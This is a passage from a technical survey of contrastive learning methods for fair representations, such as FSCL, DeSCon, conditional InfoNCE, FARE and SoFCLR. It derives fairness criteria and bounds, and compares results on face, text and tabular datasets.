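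Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, restrict the negatives to other people from the anchor's sensitive group, for a different reason. A false match occurs when the similarity between two different people's faces exceeds the system's threshold. The threshold is set so that this is very rare, so only the most similar pairs produce false matches, and a sensitive group whose members the encoder separates poorly will have more of them. Comparing an anchor with others from its own group trains the encoder to separate these pairs.

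DeSCon adds the SupCon loss to ArcFace, a standard face recognition loss that pulls each embedding towards a learned centre for the person shown. It was tested with three sets of negatives: everyone else in the batch, only people from the anchor's sensitive group, and only the ten photographs of other people in that group that are most similar to the anchor. The training data cover four ethnic categories, and the balanced training set has over 1.3 million photographs of more than 28,000 people.

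The Gini coefficient here measures how unequal the false match rates are across sensitive groups. It is 0 if all groups have the same rate and 1 if one group has all the false matches. RFW, BFW and VGGFace2 are sets of test photographs, and the number after each name is the depth of the network.

| Training data | Test | ArcFace alone | All negatives | Same sensitive group | Ten most similar in the same sensitive group |
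|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | RFW, 50 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Balanced | RFW, 100 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Balanced | BFW, 50 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Balanced | BFW, 100 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Balanced | VGGFace2, 50 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Balanced | VGGFace2, 100 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Imbalanced | RFW, 50 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Imbalanced | BFW, 50 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

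Using the ten most similar negatives reduced inequality in all eight tests. Using everyone from the same sensitive group increased it in two tests, and using all negatives increased it in four. The share of genuine pairs that the system accepted stayed about the same or rose by up to 2 points. These results fit the researchers' explanation that the most similar pairs are the ones that matter.

The RFW results are much less certain than they look. Every RFW score in the paper is within 0.001 of an odd multiple of 1/33, which is what just eleven false matches divided among four sensitive groups of equal size would produce. If that is how the scores arose, the improvement from 0.64 to 0.58 amounts to one false match occurring in a different group. The VGGFace2 results should be more reliable, because the researchers compared every possible pair of photographs within each sensitive group. The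 improvements there were smaller, from 0.79 to 0.77 and from 0.87 to 0.80.

The best choice of negatives may also depend on the main loss. When Linghu and colleagues replaced ArcFace with the newer AdaFace loss, the ten most similar negatives gave a score of 0.64 on RFW, while the other two choices gave 0.58. By the same count, the difference is again one false match.

### The methods side by side

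| Method | Positives | Negatives | Labels needed | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSCL, Park and colleagues | Same target label | Different target label, same attribute value | Both, in training | Photographs of faces and pets |
| Subtracted loss, Shen and colleagues | Same target label | Same attribute value, whatever the target label | Both, in training | Text and photographs |
| FairKL, Barbano and colleagues | Same target label, with distances that don't depend on the attribute | Different target label, with the same condition on distances | Target label; attribute either known or estimated | Images of digits, objects and faces |
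| SHaSaM, Majee and Iyer | Same target label, different attribute value, least similar | Different target label, same attribute value, most similar | Both, in training | Photographs of faces |
| FairContrast, Tayebi and colleagues | Same outcome; from the other sensitive group if the anchor is privileged and has the favourable outcome, otherwise from its own | Different outcome, or everyone else in the batch | Both, in training | Tables of personal data |
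| FairNet with full labels, Zhou and colleagues | Average of majority examples with the same target label | Average of examples with a different target label | Both in training; attribute also at test time | Photographs of faces, and text |
| DeSCon, Linghu and colleagues | Same person | Most similar photographs of other people in the same sensitive group | Identity and attribute, in training | Photographs for face recognition |

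## Which fairness criterion does a contrastive loss enforce?

An embedding can be independent of gender across everyone, which gives demographic parity, or only among people with the same target label, which gives equalized odds. In CelebA, the first means that the embeddings of all women have the same distribution as those of all men. The second means that this holds separately for people labelled attractive and people labelled unattractive. If the base rate of the target label differs between genders, no useful classifier can satisfy both criteria.

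### From the embedding to the prediction

In the notation used earlier, independence across everyone is $I(Z;S) = 0$, and independence given the label is $I(Z;S \mid Y) = 0$. Both carry over to the predictions, because the classifier sees only the embedding. If women's and men's embeddings have the same distribution, any rule for turning embeddings into decisions accepts the same share of each. The same argument among truly positive people gives equal true positive rates, and among truly negative people it gives equal false positive rates. The general statement is the data-processing inequality:

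$$I(\hat{Y};S) \le I(Z;S), \qquad I(\hat{Y};S \mid Y) \le I(Z;S \mid Y)$$

No real encoder reduces $I(Z;S)$ to exactly zero. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, point out that the inequality limits information, not the parity gap. They prove the missing step, that a small $I(Z;S)$ forces a small parity gap for every classifier. But $I(Z;S)$ has to be very small. With equal numbers of women and men, 0.007 bits is enough to allow a parity gap of 0.10, while knowing someone's gender for certain takes 1 bit.

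Whether a loss aims at demographic parity or equalized odds depends on whom it makes alike:

| Method | What training makes alike across sensitive groups | Criterion it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracted loss, Shen and colleagues | The average embedding of everyone | Demographic parity |
| Information penalty, Gupta and colleagues | The whole distribution of embeddings | Demographic parity |
| FSCL, Park and colleagues | Embeddings of people with the same target label | Equalized odds |
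| SHaSaM, Majee and Iyer | Embeddings of people with the same target label | Equalized odds |
| FairKL, Barbano and colleagues | Distances from an anchor, separately for positives and negatives | Equalized odds |
| FairNet, Zhou and colleagues | Minority embeddings and the majority average for the same label | Equalized odds |
| FairContrast, Tayebi and colleagues | Embeddings of people with the favourable outcome | Equal opportunity |

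Losses that condition on the sensitive attribute but not the target label are also meant to produce demographic parity. None of the losses in the table guarantees its criterion after a finite amount of training.

### What demographic parity costs

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, the error rates of the two sensitive groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates. The proof is short. Let $b_w$ and $b_m$ be the base rates of women and men, $e_w$ and $e_m$ their error rates, and $r$ the share of each that the classifier labels positive. Only misclassified people can make $r$ differ from a base rate, so $|b_w - r| \le e_w$ and $|b_m - r| \le e_m$. Therefore

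$$|b_w - b_m| \;\le\; |b_w - r| + |r - b_m| \;\le\; e_w + e_m$$

In CelebA's training set, 68% of women and 28% of men have the "attractive" label. Under demographic parity, the error rates for women and men must add up to at least about 0.40, so at least one of them is 0.20 or more, however good the encoder is. A classifier with access to every true label could classify the right 68% of women as attractive, but it would then have to classify 68% of men as attractive too, and 40% of men would get the wrong label. Its overall accuracy would be 83%, the highest possible under exact parity on these data.

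The bound is a lower limit on errors and doesn't measure how much accuracy a real classifier would lose under parity. Ordinary classifiers already mislabel about 20% of faces on this task. If they do so equally often for women and men, the error rates for the two groups add up to about 0.40.

The floor drops by the size of any parity gap that remains. Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on Adult, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes, so the floor at exact parity is 0.197. They trained a network against an adversary and varied the adversary's weight:

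| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Most of the parity gap disappeared with less than one extra point of overall error. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 then added another 3.5 points of error and barely reduced the gap further. Much of the added error at the highest weight therefore came from too much adversarial training, not from the bound.

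### Why equalized odds avoids the floor

A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates, so the criterion doesn't require any errors. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) uses this to adapt adversarial training, giving each target label its own adversary that tries to predict the sensitive attribute among people with that label. The paper also proves that if the groups' embeddings match perfectly within each label, every classifier built on them satisfies equalized odds and has a parity gap no larger than the base rate difference.

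The size of that gap follows from the definitions. With equal true and false positive rates in both sensitive groups,

$$\text{parity gap} = |b_w - b_m| \times |\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}|$$

If the base rates differ, the gap is zero only when the classifier accepts truly positive and truly negative people at the same rate, which makes it useless for telling them apart.

This formula helps check which criterion a method has achieved. FSCL+ predicts attractiveness in CelebA with 79.1% accuracy, and about half the faces are labeled attractive, so its true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by roughly 0.58. Exact equalized odds would leave a parity gap of about 0.24, and Majee and Iyer measured 0.26. Nearly all of FSCL+'s parity gap is therefore what we'd expect from a method that equalizes error rates.

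FairContrast, however, seems to reach near-parity on Adult by having different error rates for women and men. Tayebi and colleagues report a parity gap of at most 0.026 and an accuracy of 84.4%. With the base rates above, a classifier that satisfied equalized odds with a parity gap this small could be at most 79% accurate. So if their data have similar base rates, FairContrast must violate equalized odds.

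### A loss derived from equalized odds

In *Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification*, Chi, Shand and colleagues (2022) look for a contrastive loss that would produce equalized odds. They want to minimise $I(Z;S \mid Y)$, which is hard to estimate for an embedding with hundreds of dimensions. So they introduce $Z'$, the embedding of an altered version of the same text, made for instance by translating it into another language and back.

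They assume that $Z'$ and the label together almost determine $Z$. Formally, $H(Z \mid Z', Y) \le \epsilon$, where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about $Z$, and $\epsilon$ is a small number. This is a natural thing to hope for, since contrastive training pulls the two views together. Their lemma then says that

$$I(Z;S \mid Y) \;\approx\; I(Z;Z' \mid Y) - I(Z;Z' \mid S, Y)$$

with an error of at most $\epsilon$ in either direction.

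The right-hand side is the information the two views share given the label, minus the information they share given both the label and the sensitive attribute. Suppose the label is occupation, the sensitive attribute is gender, and each occupation has as many women as men. Suppose also that the embedding records gender (1 bit) and five bits of other detail, identically in both views. The views then share 6 bits given occupation and 5 bits given occupation and gender, so the difference is the one bit about gender.

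To prove the lemma, write each mutual information as a difference of entropies. The right-hand side becomes

$$I(Z;S \mid Y) + H(Z \mid Z', S, Y) - H(Z \mid Z', Y)$$

Both added entropies lie between 0 and $\epsilon$, because knowing $S$ as well can only reduce the uncertainty about $Z$. Their difference is therefore at most $\epsilon$ in absolute value.

Training should then lower $I(Z;Z' \mid Y)$ and raise $I(Z;Z' \mid S,Y)$. To lower the former, Chi and colleagues use the SupCon loss. To raise the latter, they add a conditional loss:

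$$\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{cond}} = -\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_{j(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{k \in G(i)} \exp(z_i \cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

Here $z_{j(i)}$ is the anchor's other view, and $G(i)$ contains every other view in the batch that shares the anchor's target label and sensitive attribute. This is the SimCLR loss restricted to the anchor's own group. If the anchor is an image of a smiling woman, the encoder has to distinguish the image's other view from views of other smiling women, and gender doesn't help because they all share it.

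The encoder minimises the SupCon loss plus $\lambda$ times the conditional loss. SupCon pulls the representation of a smiling woman towards those of smiling women and smiling men alike. The conditional loss pushes it away only from those of other smiling women, so the pull towards smiling men becomes relatively stronger.

The conditional loss discourages encoding gender only if the two views of each person are already nearly identical. Views that already match can't get much closer, so encoding gender among smiling women mainly raises each woman's similarity to other women, which increases the loss. If it raised every similarity by the same amount, including the similarity between one woman's two views, the fraction would stay the same and so would the loss.

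### Where the derivation relies on assumptions

The lemma's proof relies on entropy being nonnegative. Entropy is always nonnegative for discrete variables, but it can be negative for continuous ones. Embeddings are normally treated as continuous, so $H(Z \mid Z', Y) \le \epsilon$ doesn't give the stated bound for them.

The link to SupCon is looser still. Chi and colleagues derive an upper bound on $I(Z;Z' \mid Y)$ from the probability that two unrelated texts with the same label would produce each other's embeddings as views. They assume that this probability is proportional to similarity, and conclude that pulling same-label texts together lowers the bound. SupCon does pull them together, but its loss isn't the bound. This argument is also in tension with their first assumption. If the two views of a text match exactly, texts with different embeddings have zero probability of being views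 of each other, and the bound is infinite unless every text in the class has the same embedding.

The bound behind the conditional loss also holds for continuous embeddings, but it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of examples compared. With 28 occupations and two genders, a batch of 256 biographies has fewer than five per group on average. Rare groups will often have one or none, so the conditional loss has few examples to compare there.

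I would read the theory as a good motivation for the loss, then, and not as a guarantee of equalized odds.

### Does SupCon remove gender or encode it?

In this theory, SupCon removes information about the sensitive attribute, whereas Park and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that encoding the attribute lowers the SupCon loss. The two claims are compatible because they concern different stages of training. If training mapped everyone with the same label to a single point, the embedding would reveal only the label, and equalized odds would hold. Before training reaches that state, an encoder can still lower its loss by encoding gender.

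Researchers call the end state class collapse. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that optimising SupCon often leads to it. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) finds that, in the setting it analyses, minimising the loss collapses the classes on the training data but not necessarily on new data. The minimiser with the smallest weights does collapse them on new data, so collapse there depends on the training algorithm as well as the loss.

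In practice, training doesn't reach full collapse. Park and colleagues found separate clusters for women and men within each label. In Chi and colleagues' plots of biographies, people of the same gender also tended to form small clusters within an occupation, with either cross-entropy or SupCon. Adding the conditional loss mixed the genders more.

Collapsing representations to points doesn't guarantee equalized odds, because the encoder can map people to the wrong point. An encoder that maps every face to one of two points has in effect classified it. If it maps attractive men to the "unattractive" point more often than it does attractive women, equalized odds fails.

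The conditional loss also discourages each class from collapsing to a single point. If the anchor coincides with all $n$ views in $G(i)$, its conditional loss is $\log n$, so the formula doesn't give the ideal case Chi and colleagues describe, in which each class is a single point and both losses are zero. The two losses therefore conflict, and $\lambda$ sets the compromise between compact classes and spread-out groups.

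### Removing gender by projection

The strongest competitor in the tests of this loss was iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. This is the projection method from Shen and colleagues' comparison. It leaves the encoder unchanged, and each round removes the direction $w$ that a linear classifier for gender relies on:

$$z \;\to\; z - \frac{w \cdot z}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

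Another classifier can usually find gender in the remaining directions, so one round isn't enough. The experiment on BERT embeddings of biographies used 300 classifiers.

INLP can be used for either criterion. If each classifier is trained on the whole dataset, the projection removes gender across everyone, as demographic parity requires. In their fairness experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues instead trained each classifier on people from one randomly chosen occupation, which removes gender within occupations and so suits equalized odds.

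On the biographies, this cut the root mean square gap in true positive rates from 18.4 to 9.5 points with BERT, while accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. With simple word counts in place of BERT, the gap fell from 20.3 to 12.4 points and accuracy rose slightly, from 78.2% to 80.1%. On a set of tweets where 80% of the happy ones were in African American English, the gap fell from 45 to 15 points, but accuracy fell much further than on the biographies, from 84% to 67%. Some of the lost accuracy had presumably come from using dialect to guess sentiment.

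The projection removes only the information that a linear classifier can use. In a test on word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Ravfogel and colleagues say the method isn't designed to ensure any fairness criterion and doesn't protect against non-linear classifiers.

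Later work has tried to reduce the computation the projection needs or make it remove more information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changes the rest of the embedding less. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear classifier with a neural network and uses the network's gradients to choose what to remove.

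### Tests on toxic comments and biographies

Chi and colleagues tested their loss on two text datasets, with BERT as the encoder and five random seeds per experiment. The first has 42,906 online comments that mention a race or ethnicity. The task is to detect toxic comments, and the sensitive attribute is whether the comment mentions Black people, not the race of its author. The second is the collection of biographies, which covers 393,423 people and from which they removed names and pronouns.

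They measure performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags. Their equalized odds gap adds the differences in true and false positive rates, and would be 0.30 for the example classifier in the first section. For biographies they also add up the gaps for all 28 occupations, so scores on the two datasets aren't comparable.

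A larger $\lambda$ shrank the gap and lowered the F1 score in both the usual two-stage training and a one-stage version that adds cross-entropy and trains everything together. Varying $\lambda$ over the same range changed the gap more in two-stage training, with comparable or better F1 scores.

A plausible reason is that in one-stage training, cross-entropy keeps updating the encoder and can push it to use gender. The FSCL+ experiments also suggest this, since retraining a fair encoder with cross-entropy brought back most of the bias.

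Two-stage training worked well for Chi and colleagues on 28 occupations, but the two-stage version by Shen and colleagues reached only 56.6% accuracy on the same kind of task. Shen and colleagues' subtraction cancels SupCon's denominator, which pushes different occupations apart. Chi and colleagues keep the denominator, and that may well explain the difference, although they also trained BERT itself, whereas Shen and colleagues left it frozen.

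Two-stage training and INLP had the best trade-offs overall:

- **Biographies.** The two were about equally good, but two-stage training varied less between seeds.
- **Toxic comments, F1 around 0.58.** Two-stage training had a smaller gap and varied less.
- **Toxic comments, F1 between 0.62 and 0.64.** INLP did better.
- **Toxic comments, highest F1.** Only two-stage training reached the top scores.

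Adversarial training, the older approach, did clearly worse than the contrastive loss and was less stable, even after the researchers adapted it to equalized odds by conditioning the adversaries on the label. But the contrastive loss didn't clearly beat a projection that leaves the encoder unchanged.

The better-supported advantage of the conditional loss is its reliability. It reduced the gap across temperatures from 0.1 to 2, batch sizes from 32 to 256 and four ways of altering the text. INLP depended heavily on the encoder. It worked with the BERT encoder with the lowest validation loss, but had almost no effect on one saved at the end of the same kind of training and did poorly on one trained with SupCon.

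### Penalising the predictions instead

If only one classifier matters, we can avoid the difficulty of estimating information in a large embedding by penalising the classifier's predictions instead. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) penalises $I(\hat{Y};S \mid Y)$, the information the predictions contain about the sensitive attribute given the true label. This is easy to compute when there are few target labels and sensitive groups. For each true label, the method averages the predicted probabilities in each sensitive group and measures how far these averages are from the average for everyone with that label. It needs no adversary or contrastive bound.

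The estimate tends to be slightly too high in small batches. If yes-or-no predictions satisfy equalized odds exactly, the true value is 0, but the estimate would average about 0.008 nats with two labels, two sensitive groups and a batch of 128 (one bit is 0.69 nats).

On CelebA, Xu applied the penalty to a classifier on top of fixed ResNet-18 embeddings. Strengthening the penalty moved the classifier steadily towards equalized odds, while several competing methods lost much of their predictive power or became less fair again as their settings changed. Some competing methods looked competitive only after their probabilities had been turned into yes-or-no decisions, and the probabilities still depended on the sensitive attribute. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, since a decision can contain less information than the probability it is based on.

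The penalty doesn't change the image embedding, so a new classifier trained on it without the penalty could bring back the original unfairness.

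## What can be done without target labels?

Developers often train an encoder before they know which tasks it will serve. Their data may record each person's gender or age but contain no target labels, so FSCL's rule for choosing pairs doesn't apply directly. Half of it still works, though. Each anchor keeps SimCLR's single positive, the other view of the same input, and its negatives all come from examples with the anchor's sensitive attribute value:

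$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_{j(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{a \in A_s(i)} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

The only change from SimCLR is that $A_s(i)$ leaves out every view whose sensitive attribute differs from the anchor's. In the batch of four faces, when the anchor is a view of the smiling woman, the encoder has to distinguish her other view from the two views of the unsmiling woman, and the comparison includes no views of the men.

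### Removing the reward for encoding gender

In the step calculation, encoding gender lowered SimCLR's loss because gender distinguishes the anchor from about half of the negatives. If every negative has the anchor's gender, encoding gender doesn't change the loss, just as it didn't change FSCL's loss for positives of the anchor's own gender.

The loss then no longer rewards encoding gender, but it doesn't penalize it either. FSCL's penalty came from positives of the other gender, and here the only positive is another view of the same photograph, so its gender is always the same.

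A weaker pressure can appear later in training, as with Chi and colleagues' conditional loss. Once the two views of each photograph nearly match, the loss is lower when the women's embeddings and the men's embeddings each spread over the whole space. If both groups ended up with the same distribution, the embedding would satisfy demographic parity.

### Conditional InfoNCE

Tsai, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Contrastive Learning*, turned this idea into a general objective. They started from InfoNCE, the family of losses to which SimCLR's belongs. Take $n$ people who all have the sensitive attribute value $s$, and let $h_i$ and $h_i'$ be the encoder's embeddings of two views of person $i$. Training maximises

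$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp f(h_i, h_i', s)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp f(h_i, h_j', s)}\right] \;\le\; I(Z;Z' \mid S)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over people and attribute values. The function $f$ passes both embeddings and the attribute through a small network and divides the cosine similarity of the results by the temperature. The right-hand side is the information that the two views share beyond the sensitive attribute.

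In the earlier example of an embedding with one bit about gender and five bits of other detail, the two views share six bits. Ordinary InfoNCE can reward all six, but the conditional objective can reward only the five that are not about gender. Dropping the gender bit would leave the conditional score unchanged, as in the step calculation, so an encoder with limited capacity may score higher by storing something else instead.

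Weak-conditional InfoNCE, a variant that needs less compute, still compares only people with the same attribute value but doesn't give $s$ to the small network $f$. Its value can't exceed that of the full version, because the full version's $f$ could always ignore $s$. It differs from the loss at the start of this section only in how it draws batches.

In an experiment on speech, embeddings trained to remove the speaker's identity still revealed a great deal about who was speaking. The researchers used 100 hours of recordings from 251 people. A linear classifier identified the speaker 93.4% of the time from ordinary InfoNCE embeddings, 71.2% from conditional ones and 72.0% from weak-conditional ones, while guessing would be right about 0.4% of the time. Accuracy at recognising phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, rose slightly, from 63.6% with InfoNCE to 64.3% with the conditional version.

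The fairness experiments used the German Credit dataset, with age as the sensitive attribute, and the Adult dataset, with gender. The two older methods in the table, MIFR and L-MIFR, are designed to capture the same conditional information by reconstructing a person's data from the embedding and the attribute.

| Method | Parity gap, German Credit | AUROC, German Credit | Parity gap, Adult | AUROC, Adult |
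|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| MIFR | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| L-MIFR | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Conditional InfoNCE | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Weak-conditional InfoNCE | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.68 |

Conditioning on the attribute made the embeddings both fairer and more useful, but the contrastive versions barely beat the older ones. Conditioning seems to matter more than using a contrastive loss.

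Every method in the table, including plain InfoNCE, also had to keep the mutual information between embedding and attribute below 0.1, so the experiment doesn't test the conditional loss alone. That limit is loose, since with equal numbers of women and men it would still permit a parity gap of about 0.4. But it may explain why plain InfoNCE had the lowest AUROC, because training rewarded it for encoding gender while also limiting how much it could encode.

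### FSCL without target labels

Park and colleagues arrived at nearly the same loss in 2022, as a version of FSCL for data without target labels. The formula at the start of this section is from their appendix. Without target labels, training can't separate women who are smiling from women who aren't, so all the other women become negatives.

"Contrastive learning for fair representations" trains the encoder on CelebA without target labels, then uses the labels to train a classifier on the frozen embeddings. Gender is the sensitive attribute in both tasks, and gaps are in equalized odds, measured in percentage points.

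| Method | Attractive, gap | Attractive, accuracy | Big nose, gap | Big nose, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 29.4 | 75.7 | 16.4 | 82.0 |
| SimCLR with an adversary | 21.9 | 72.3 | 13.7 | 82.3 |
| FSCL without target labels | 14.8 | 74.6 | 6.1 | 80.8 |

For attractiveness, the modified FSCL halved SimCLR's gap and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. The adversary narrowed the gap by only a quarter and lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. For big noses, FSCL again had by far the smallest gap but was the least accurate of the three.

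This loss is meant to produce demographic parity, not equalized odds. With CelebA's base rates for attractiveness and an accuracy of about 75%, exact parity would require an equalized odds gap of at least 20 points, with the errors now favouring men. The measured gap of 14.8 points therefore implies that the classifier didn't reach parity. If the loss had removed gender more completely, its score in this table could have been worse.

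### What if the attribute has many values?

Restricting negatives to people who share the anchor's attribute is easy with two genders but harder with age, skin tone or a combination of several attributes. If the anchor is 80 years old, the batch may contain no other 80-year-olds. *Conditional Contrastive Learning with Kernel* (Tsai, Li et al., 2022) uses everyone in the batch as a negative but weights them by how close their attribute is to the anchor's. For the 80-year-old, people between 70 and 90 get the highest weights.

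For a batch of $b$ people, let $f_{ij}$ be the similarity between one view of person $i$ and the other view of person $j$, divided by the temperature. The loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp f_{ii}}{\exp f_{ii} + (b-1)\sum_{j=1}^{b} w_{ij} \exp f_{ij}}, \qquad W = (M + \lambda I)^{-1} M$$

The entries of $W$ are the weights $w_{ij}$. The matrix $M$ contains the similarity between each pair of people's attribute values, measured by a kernel, a formula the researcher chooses in advance. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ controls how widely the weights spread.

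A simple case shows that this extends the earlier rule. Suppose the kernel is 1 for two people of the same gender and 0 otherwise, and the batch has $m$ women. When the anchor is a woman, the matrix gives every woman a weight of $1/(m+\lambda)$ and every man a weight of zero. The sum is then close to an average over the women, as with same-gender negatives.

The researchers tested the method on ColorMNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits on backgrounds of random colours. Colour is the sensitive attribute and can take any value. The obvious alternative to kernel weights is to sort the colours into clusters and take negatives from the anchor's cluster. With ten clusters, this gave an accuracy of 85.9%, compared with 86.4% for kernel weights. Both removed about the same amount of colour information, so the kernel's main advantage is that nobody has to choose the number of clusters. That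 choice matters because more clusters generally removed more colour information, but accuracy peaked at ten clusters and then fell.

### Learning the weights by attention

With a fixed kernel, the researcher must choose in advance which attribute values count as close. *An Attention-Based Framework for Fair Contrastive Learning* (Nielsen and Nguyen, 2024) introduces FARE, a method that instead learns the weights using attention, the mechanism transformers use to weight their inputs.

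The derivation starts from what the loss needs, which is the average of $\exp f_{ij}$ over people who have the anchor's attribute value $s_i$. A standard statistical estimate takes everyone in the batch and weights them by a bell curve centred on that value:

$$\frac{\sum_j \exp(-\lVert s_i - s_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)\,\exp f_{ij}}{\sum_j \exp(-\lVert s_i - s_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the width of the curve. If the attribute vectors have length one, $\lVert s_i - s_j\rVert^2$ equals $2 - 2\,s_i \cdot s_j$. The constant part appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, which leaves weights proportional to $\exp(s_i \cdot s_j/\sigma^2)$. Dividing by their sum gives a softmax, the function that attention uses. Nielsen and Nguyen then let training adjust the comparison through two matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$:

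$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((W_Q s_i)\cdot(W_K s_j)/\rho\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((W_Q s_i)\cdot(W_K s_k)/\rho\big)}$$

The number $\rho$ replaces $\sigma^2$. The loss has $\exp f_{ii} + \sum_j p_{ij}\exp f_{ij}$ in the denominator and is otherwise like the kernel version.

Ordinary attention has a third matrix, which transforms the values before they are averaged. FARE leaves it out because training could use it to drive the loss to zero without learning anything useful. A milder shortcut seems to remain, since training can also lower the loss by moving weight away from the negatives most similar to the anchor. If the encoder already encodes colour, those negatives are the digits with the anchor's colour, which should get the most weight.

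SparseFARE limits this by giving some negatives a weight of exactly zero. It uses locality-sensitive hashing, which multiplies each attribute vector by a random matrix and assigns it to a bucket, so that similar vectors usually land together. Only people in the same bucket, or in practice in neighbouring buckets, can be each other's negatives. SparseFARE also needs less computation to find the weights. The amount grows only slightly faster than the batch size, compared with the square of the batch size for FARE and the cube for the kernel method.

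The table covers ColorMNIST and CelebA. Colour error is the mean squared error of a linear model that predicts colour from the embedding, so a higher error means less colour information remains. On CelebA, the target label is attractiveness and the sensitive attributes are gender and age together.

| Method | ColorMNIST, accuracy | ColorMNIST, colour error | CelebA, accuracy | CelebA, equalized odds gap |
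|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness correction | 84.1 | 48.8 | 77.7 | 39.6 |
| Ten colour clusters | 85.9 | 64.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Kernel weights | 86.4 | 64.7 | 69.9 to 71.1 | 20.8 to 22.4 |
| FARE | 85.7 | 68.4 | 73.7 | 23.5 |
| SparseFARE | 86.4 | 74.0 | 70.4 | 18.7 |

SparseFARE removed the most colour information on ColorMNIST and had the smallest fairness gap on CelebA. On CelebA, plain FARE was more accurate but slightly less fair than all five kernels tested, as one would expect if training shifts some weight to the wrong negatives. FARE doesn't show this problem on ColorMNIST, but its lead over the kernel there is within the variation between runs.

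CelebA is an odd test for these methods. Two binary attributes make only four combinations, so one could choose negatives that match the anchor on both. The main CelebA comparison doesn't include that option. The gaps also aren't comparable with Park and colleagues' results, which treat gender alone as the sensitive attribute.

### Adding an adversary with a convergence guarantee

Qi, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Optimization for Adversarial Fair Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, return to adversarial training rather than changing how negatives are chosen. Their method, SoFCLR, adds an adversary to a contrastive loss. Only the adversary needs sensitive labels, so the method can also use images that lack these labels.

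Adversarial training is often unstable, and the contrastive loss adds a difficulty of its own. SoFCLR compares each image with the whole dataset, not just with its batch. Its loss contains the logarithm of an average over all those comparisons, and the logarithm of a batch's average is a biased estimate of that. The algorithm therefore keeps a running estimate for each image:

$$u_i \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,u_i + \gamma \times (\text{average over the current batch})$$

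where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly new batches replace the old estimate. Training can then use small batches, because errors in individual batches largely average out.

Qi and colleagues prove that the algorithm can bring the gradient of the full objective as close to zero as desired. The number of steps grows with the fourth power of the precision required, as it does in ordinary training on non-convex problems. The proof assumes, among other things, that following the adversary's gradient always leads the adversary towards its best solution. Earlier work had established this property for very wide networks.

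SoFCLR is guaranteed to converge to a point with zero gradient, but that point may not be the best solution, and the guarantee doesn't cover fairness. A separate result shows that the best solution to the adversarial part alone, with unlimited capacity, makes the embedding independent of the attribute. But SoFCLR also minimises a contrastive loss that rewards encoding gender, so the best solution to the combined objective can retain some gender information.

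In the experiments, 5% of the CelebA training images had sensitive labels. The first three columns of results are for attractiveness and gender on CelebA. For the last two columns, the researchers kept the encoders trained on CelebA and fitted a classifier to predict gender on UTK Face, with age as the sensitive attribute. SogCLR is the same method without the adversary.

| Method | Equalized odds gap, CelebA | Parity gap, CelebA | Accuracy, CelebA | Equalized odds gap, UTK Face | Accuracy, UTK Face |
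|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 26.6 | 45.0 | 80.1 | 6.9 | 89.0 |
| SogCLR | 25.4 | 44.5 | 80.5 | 6.3 | 89.7 |
| SimCLR with a conditional loss | 22.2 | 39.6 | 79.9 | 5.8 | 89.8 |
| SoFCLR | 14.9 | 36.5 | 80.0 | 4.5 | 89.4 |

SoFCLR had the smallest fairness gaps and lost almost no accuracy. The UTK Face result is especially relevant because the encoder was not trained on that dataset or for that task. On CelebA, however, the demographic parity gap, which the theory is meant to reduce, was still 36.5 points, not far below the roughly 40 points of a perfect classifier.

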